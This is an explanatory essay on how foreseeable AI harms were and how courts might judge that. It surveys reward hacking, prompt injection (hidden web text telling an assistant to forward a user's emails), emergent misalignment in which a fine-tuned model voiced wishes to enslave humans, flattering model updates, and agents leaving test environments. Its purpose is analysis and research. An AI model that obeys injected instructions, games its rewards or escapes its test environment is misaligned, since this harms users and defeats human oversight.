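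Warnings from business partners and users can also be evidence that a harm was foreseeable. The Kentucky Attorney General's lawsuit against Character.AI cites a letter from Disney demanding that the company remove Disney characters because its chatbots were "known" to be harmful to children in some cases. The letter proves that Disney complained, but a court would still have to decide whether Disney was right.

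A company's own tests are usually the best evidence that it could foresee a harm, which gives companies an incentive not to run them. Suppose the chatbot company studies 5,000 teenagers for six months and finds that 8% try to stop using the chatbot and fail. If it releases the product unchanged, a plaintiff's lawyer will use the study to show the jury that the company knew of the risk. A competitor that never ran such a study would not face this evidence. The study may also support punitive damages, which often require proof that a company knowingly disregarded a danger.

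"Should have known" applies to the competitor too, which in theory removes this advantage. But the plaintiff has to prove what a search would have found, and that is hard when only the company has the data. The incentive not to search is therefore weakest for hazards that outsiders can discover, such as a chatbot that taunts a suicidal user, and strongest for those visible only in months of private conversations.

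The incentive mainly affects companies that wouldn't act on what they found. If the company in the example fixes the problem, fewer teenagers get hurt and it faces fewer lawsuits. Hazards that are expensive to fix, or that a company can reduce but not remove, are more difficult, because an honest company creates evidence against itself by investigating them, even if it does its best.

Companies may avoid investigating risks if the findings could be used against them in court, and legal duties to investigate help counter this. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, but this doesn't help when the company never studied the risk. American federal courts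 generally don't let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove negligence, though this protection often doesn't extend to the investigation that led to them. Lawmakers could protect findings that a company promptly reports and acts on, but they should not protect findings that it hides or ignores.

### Hindsight bias

People who know that something happened tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how this *hindsight bias* affects judgements of negligence in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Some participants decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Others learned that the city had not taken the precaution and a flood had followed, and decided whether the city had been negligent. Both groups read the same background evidence and had the same threshold, a flood risk of more than 10%.

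Only 24% of the people looking ahead thought the precaution necessary, but 57% of those looking back found the city negligent. Some adjustment is reasonable, because a flood is evidence that floods are more likely than people thought, but one flood is weak evidence. A third group also learned of the flood and received a warning about hindsight, but the warning made no significant difference. A judge's instruction to ignore the outcome may therefore have little effect on jurors.

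In the suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow claims that the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT would have alerted any reasonable person (Mealey's *Widow Alleges ChatGPT Encouraged Florida State Shooting*, 2026). She also argues that ChatGPT should have realised what the combination of his messages would lead to (LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI answers that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) sides with the company, describing the answers as neutral information in response to questions that showed no obvious murderous intent. Anyone who reads those questions now does so knowing that a shooting followed.

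A blind review would be a fairer test. An expert could mix the gunman's conversations with those of 999 other users who asked about guns, crime or past shootings, and give them to reviewers who don't know that anyone was killed. The widow's claim is strong if the reviewers pick out his conversations and few others. It is much weaker if they flag 300 people, though the company might still have had reason to stop answering all 300. The same method works for risk registers. Reviewers could read only what was available before launch, including warnings about harms that never happened, and say which warnings they would have acted on.

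Records made before an injury are less vulnerable to hindsight. The alleged flags in the Tumbler Ridge and Doe cases matter because they would show that a person or system judged the conversations dangerous before anyone knew the outcome. A court still needs to know how many other accounts the same system flagged that month. A dated risk register can similarly protect a careful company by showing what the company considered, what it rejected and why, but only if nobody can rewrite the entries afterwards.

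## Which hazards were foreseen and which were not

Dated records can show what one company foresaw. Published papers and reports can do the same for the whole field, but people can foresee a hazard more or less fully. The cases below get four separate grades:

- *Named*: someone described the harm in print before it was common.
- *Mechanism*: someone explained how it would come about, precisely enough for an engineer to test.
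- *Timing or scale*: someone was roughly right about when it would arrive or how large it would be.
- *Acted on*: someone changed a product, a rule or a plan because of the warning, before the harm was common.

A 2015 warning that "AI could harm children" would earn only the first grade. A warning that companion apps would reward long conversations, and that by 2025 this would keep many lonely teenagers awake, would earn the first three grades. It would also earn the fourth if a company had limited late-night use in response.

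### Hazards that people described in print

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, describes *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on its objective in an easy way that defeats the designer's purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might cover the mess up. Google Research (2016) called this and related problems minor at the time but important for future systems. This prediction was right, but it gave no date, which made it hard to get wrong.

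Six months later, OpenAI described a boat-racing program that went round in circles hitting the same targets for points and never finished the race. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, which OpenAI withdrew in 2025, also fits the description of reward hacking, although researchers had worked on the problem for years by then.

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), 26 experts forecast rapid growth in cybercrime and the misuse of drones over the next decade, and an unprecedented rise in bots that manipulate elections and the news, according to Insurance Journal's *Experts Warn on Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They also described fake videos of political leaders.

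"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" attributed the hazards it foresaw mainly to cheap automated labour. In comments published by the University of Cambridge, Miles Brundage, one of its lead authors, pointed to AI systems that perform worse than humans but are much easier to scale. For example, a scammer who can personalise a million messages doesn't need each one to be brilliant.

The forecast about fraud seems right so far, since fraud makes up a growing share of the incidents that the MIT AI Risk Initiative has coded, though publicity affects that share. Responses to the risk have been uneven. In February 2019 OpenAI, one of the organisations behind the report, withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse such as fake news and impersonation. But most published risk frameworks still omit fraud.

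Warnings about attachment to chatbots are much older. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. His secretary knew it was only a program, but she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum warned that even brief contact with a simple program could cause delusional thinking in normal people.

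He understood part of the mechanism, that users supply the meaning themselves and then credit the program with understanding them. He did not describe a chatbot that remembers a user for months, or one whose training rewards it for pleasing people. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues did imagine large-scale use. In 1966 they suggested that a computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour, but they saw this as a benefit.

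Later warnings, such as the one from Google's researchers, were more specific. But OpenAI's standard safety tests did not cover emotional reliance until almost 50 years after Weizenbaum's book.

### Surprises

In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. For instance, an attacker might use invisible text on a web page to tell an AI assistant to forward its user's emails. The programmer Simon Willison named the problem in September 2022, after the engineer Riley Goodside showed that users could make GPT-3 ignore its previous directions by telling it to.

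DeepMind's taxonomy of that year would not have helped a developer anticipate prompt injection, because security attacks did not fit its categories. But security engineers had known about a similar attack, SQL injection, since the late 1990s. An attacker types a command into a web form, and the website's database carries it out. Prompt injection was therefore close to an unknown known in the awareness matrix.

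OWASP put prompt injection first in its 2023 list of risks for applications built on language models. Developers usually prevent injection attacks on databases by sending commands and data separately. This doesn't carry over easily to language models, because they read both as one stream of text.

*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that results from narrow training. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts how Jan Betley and his colleagues at the non-profit Truthful AI discovered it by accident. They had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with unlabelled security flaws to see whether the model could describe its own behaviour. The model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40.

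The low second score made the researchers suspicious, so they asked the model some harmless questions. In its answers, the model said it wished to enslave humans and suggested baking muffins with antifreeze for an unwanted husband. It gave malicious answers 20% of the time on one selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers.

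*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts failed to predict this result in a preregistered survey. Some people who worry about AI said afterwards that they had always expected training to generalise in strange ways. That may be true, but such a broad expectation gives a developer no reason to test a coding model on unrelated subjects such as marriage advice.

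Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is predictable. Before the harmful training, they used the models' internals to measure how far each test question lay from the training data. The closer the question, the more malicious the answer tended to be after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Changing the format of the data, for example from advice to code, while keeping the content the same roughly halved the misbehaviour.

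This could help developers predict which questions will go wrong. But Li, Dai and colleagues already knew about the phenomenon when they tried to predict it, so their result doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen it in 2024. Researchers also still dispute the mechanism. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it far from universal in 12 open models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the competing explanations are hard to compare because researchers have tested them on different data and models.

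Researchers have since produced emergent misalignment through reward hacking as well. The 2016 warning that a system might cheat at its task was correct but incomplete, because learning to cheat can also change how a model behaves elsewhere.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described flaws that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found in cryptographic algorithms, rather than in the software that implements them. One was in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In about 60 hours, and for roughly $100,000, the model found an attack that reduced the expected computation needed to break HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. No system in use depended on HAWK.

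More serious findings became public on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

Earlier taxonomies listed this hazard only in general terms. A weakness in the mathematics of encryption could fit under MIT's subdomains for cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities, or under cyber offence in the EU's code of practice, but none of these three categories names it. An entry in the MIT repository may well mention encryption, but a developer who tested only for malware and software bugs could have counted all three categories as covered.

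The timing surprised even the companies. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that at least three of them told the US government they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The government asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Anthropic says that a year before its July findings, language models could not attack even the most basic ciphers.

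Encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers have also turned out to be useful against weaknesses found by AI models. Cryptographers have known since 1994 that a large quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, and NIST has published replacements based on different mathematics. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, those replacements don't share the weaknesses that the companies' models found. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

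*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* mentions that AI agents from several companies also left their test environments in 2026. Writers on AI had warned for many years about the general hazard, loss of control, but testers can't tell from that phrase which safeguard to check.

### Harms that were smaller or later than feared

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's annual survey ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. Many countries were about to hold elections, and that month some voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake Joe Biden voice told them not to vote in the primary.

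The measured damage from election deepfakes was smaller than many people had feared. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from 2024 and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They also argued that people could have made much of the deceptive material cheaply without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checkers identified around major elections. Neither figure measures how many votes changed or includes fakes spread in private messages.

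The warnings may also have prevented some harm. In February 2024, 20 technology companies promised to work against deceptive AI content in elections, and US regulators ruled that automated calls with AI-generated voices require the recipient's consent.

The 2024 results are weak evidence about later elections, because the tools keep improving and campaigns have had time to learn them. The fake videos from Kosovo that the AI Incident Database added in 2026 are evidence that people still use the tools, but not of whether anyone's vote changed.

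The fear that AI would help untrained people make dangerous viruses had some basis. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the fear that AI could help novices build a virus. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models without their usual safety filters. The novices had eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus.

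| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. However, people with AI got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

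Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their pooled estimate is that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This range makes a very large effect unlikely, but only for novices using models from mid-2025. Critics say novices may be the wrong people to test, because a trained biologist with AI could be more dangerous.

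### The cases compared

| Case | Warning | Outcome | Named | Mechanism | Timing or scale | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016 | Boat-racing program, 2016; GPT-4o, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Partly; no date given | Partly |
| Automated fraud and synthetic media | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2018 | MIT incident data, 2021–2025 | Yes | Yes | Good so far; the decade ends in 2028 | Partly |
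| Attachment to chatbots | Weizenbaum, 1976 | Studies and lawsuits, 2025–2026 | Yes | Partly | No | Very late |
| Prompt injection | None specific to AI | Goodside and Willison, 2022 | No | Only for databases | No | Only after discovery |
| Emergent misalignment | General remarks only | Betley's team, 2025, in Quanta Magazine | No | No | No | Only after discovery |
| Weaknesses in cryptography | General entries on cyber-offence | Anthropic, July 2026; joint statement, December 2026 | Only broadly | No | No; sooner than expected | Yes, because of quantum computers |
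| Election deepfakes | 2018 report; World Economic Forum, 2024 | Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No; smaller in 2024 | Yes |
| Help to novices in biology | Benchmarks and expert forecasts, 2025 | Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | Partly | No; smaller in mid-2025 | Yes |

Harms that extend an older technology were mostly easy to identify. Fraud, propaganda and biological weapons existed long before AI, so forecasters only had to ask what would happen if they became cheaper or easier. But prompt injection and code-breaking also have long histories, and the AI taxonomies either missed them or covered them only in general terms. Security engineers and cryptographers had the relevant knowledge, but it helps only if people with that expertise take part in identifying AI risks.

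Another possible explanation is that some hazards are harder to predict without studying a trained model. Reward hacking and emergent misalignment both arise in training, but researchers described reward hacking early, perhaps because they could work it out on paper. If a score differs at all from what the designer wants, there may be a way to cheat. To predict emergent misalignment, they would have had to know how a particular model had organised what it learned, for instance whether it associated insecure code with malice.

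Some harms depend on mass use, which seems to better explain why people misjudged the scale of harms than why they failed to name them. Weizenbaum needed only a few users to notice that people became attached to his chatbot, but he couldn't learn from them what would happen with hundreds of millions. By contrast, many people overestimated the use of deepfakes in elections because they assumed that campaigns able to deceive voters with the technology would do so.

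The warnings scored lowest overall on timing and scale, where they erred in both directions. A developer should probably trust a detailed warning more about what could happen than about when. Eight hand-picked cases can't establish this, but it would be easy to test on a larger set.

### Vague hits and forgotten false alarms

People still discuss all eight cases, and looking only at such cases can make forecasters seem better than they were. Suppose researchers published 200 different warnings about AI in 2016, and 12 serious harms had occurred by 2026, nine of which matched a warning. Researchers would have foreseen 75% of the harms, but only 4.5% of the warnings would have come true. A company deciding how seriously to take a new warning needs the second figure, while the first helps show whether reading old warnings is a good way to find hazards.

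People who count AI warnings rarely include cases like the fear that GPT-2 would be misused. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. One could call the fear false, or early, since later models did flood some websites with text. To count warnings fairly, people would have to set a deadline for each one before checking the outcome.

Vague warnings cause the opposite problem because they can match almost anything. One remedy would be to give reviewers a list of outcomes, half real and half invented but plausible, and ask which ones each old warning predicted. "Training will generalise in strange ways" would probably match the invented outcomes as often as the real ones, so it would get no credit. The 2016 description of reward hacking should match the real outcomes much more often than the invented ones.

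A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Researchers can sometimes check for this by removing the safeguard under controlled conditions, as Hong and colleagues did with the safety filters, but they can't rerun the 2024 elections without the companies' promises.

Forecasts recorded before the result is known avoid most of these problems. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome of the biology trial. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 16%, though the groups were small. In the survey on emergent misalignment, by contrast, experts did not expect an effect that turned out to be real.

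After seeing the trial's results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030.
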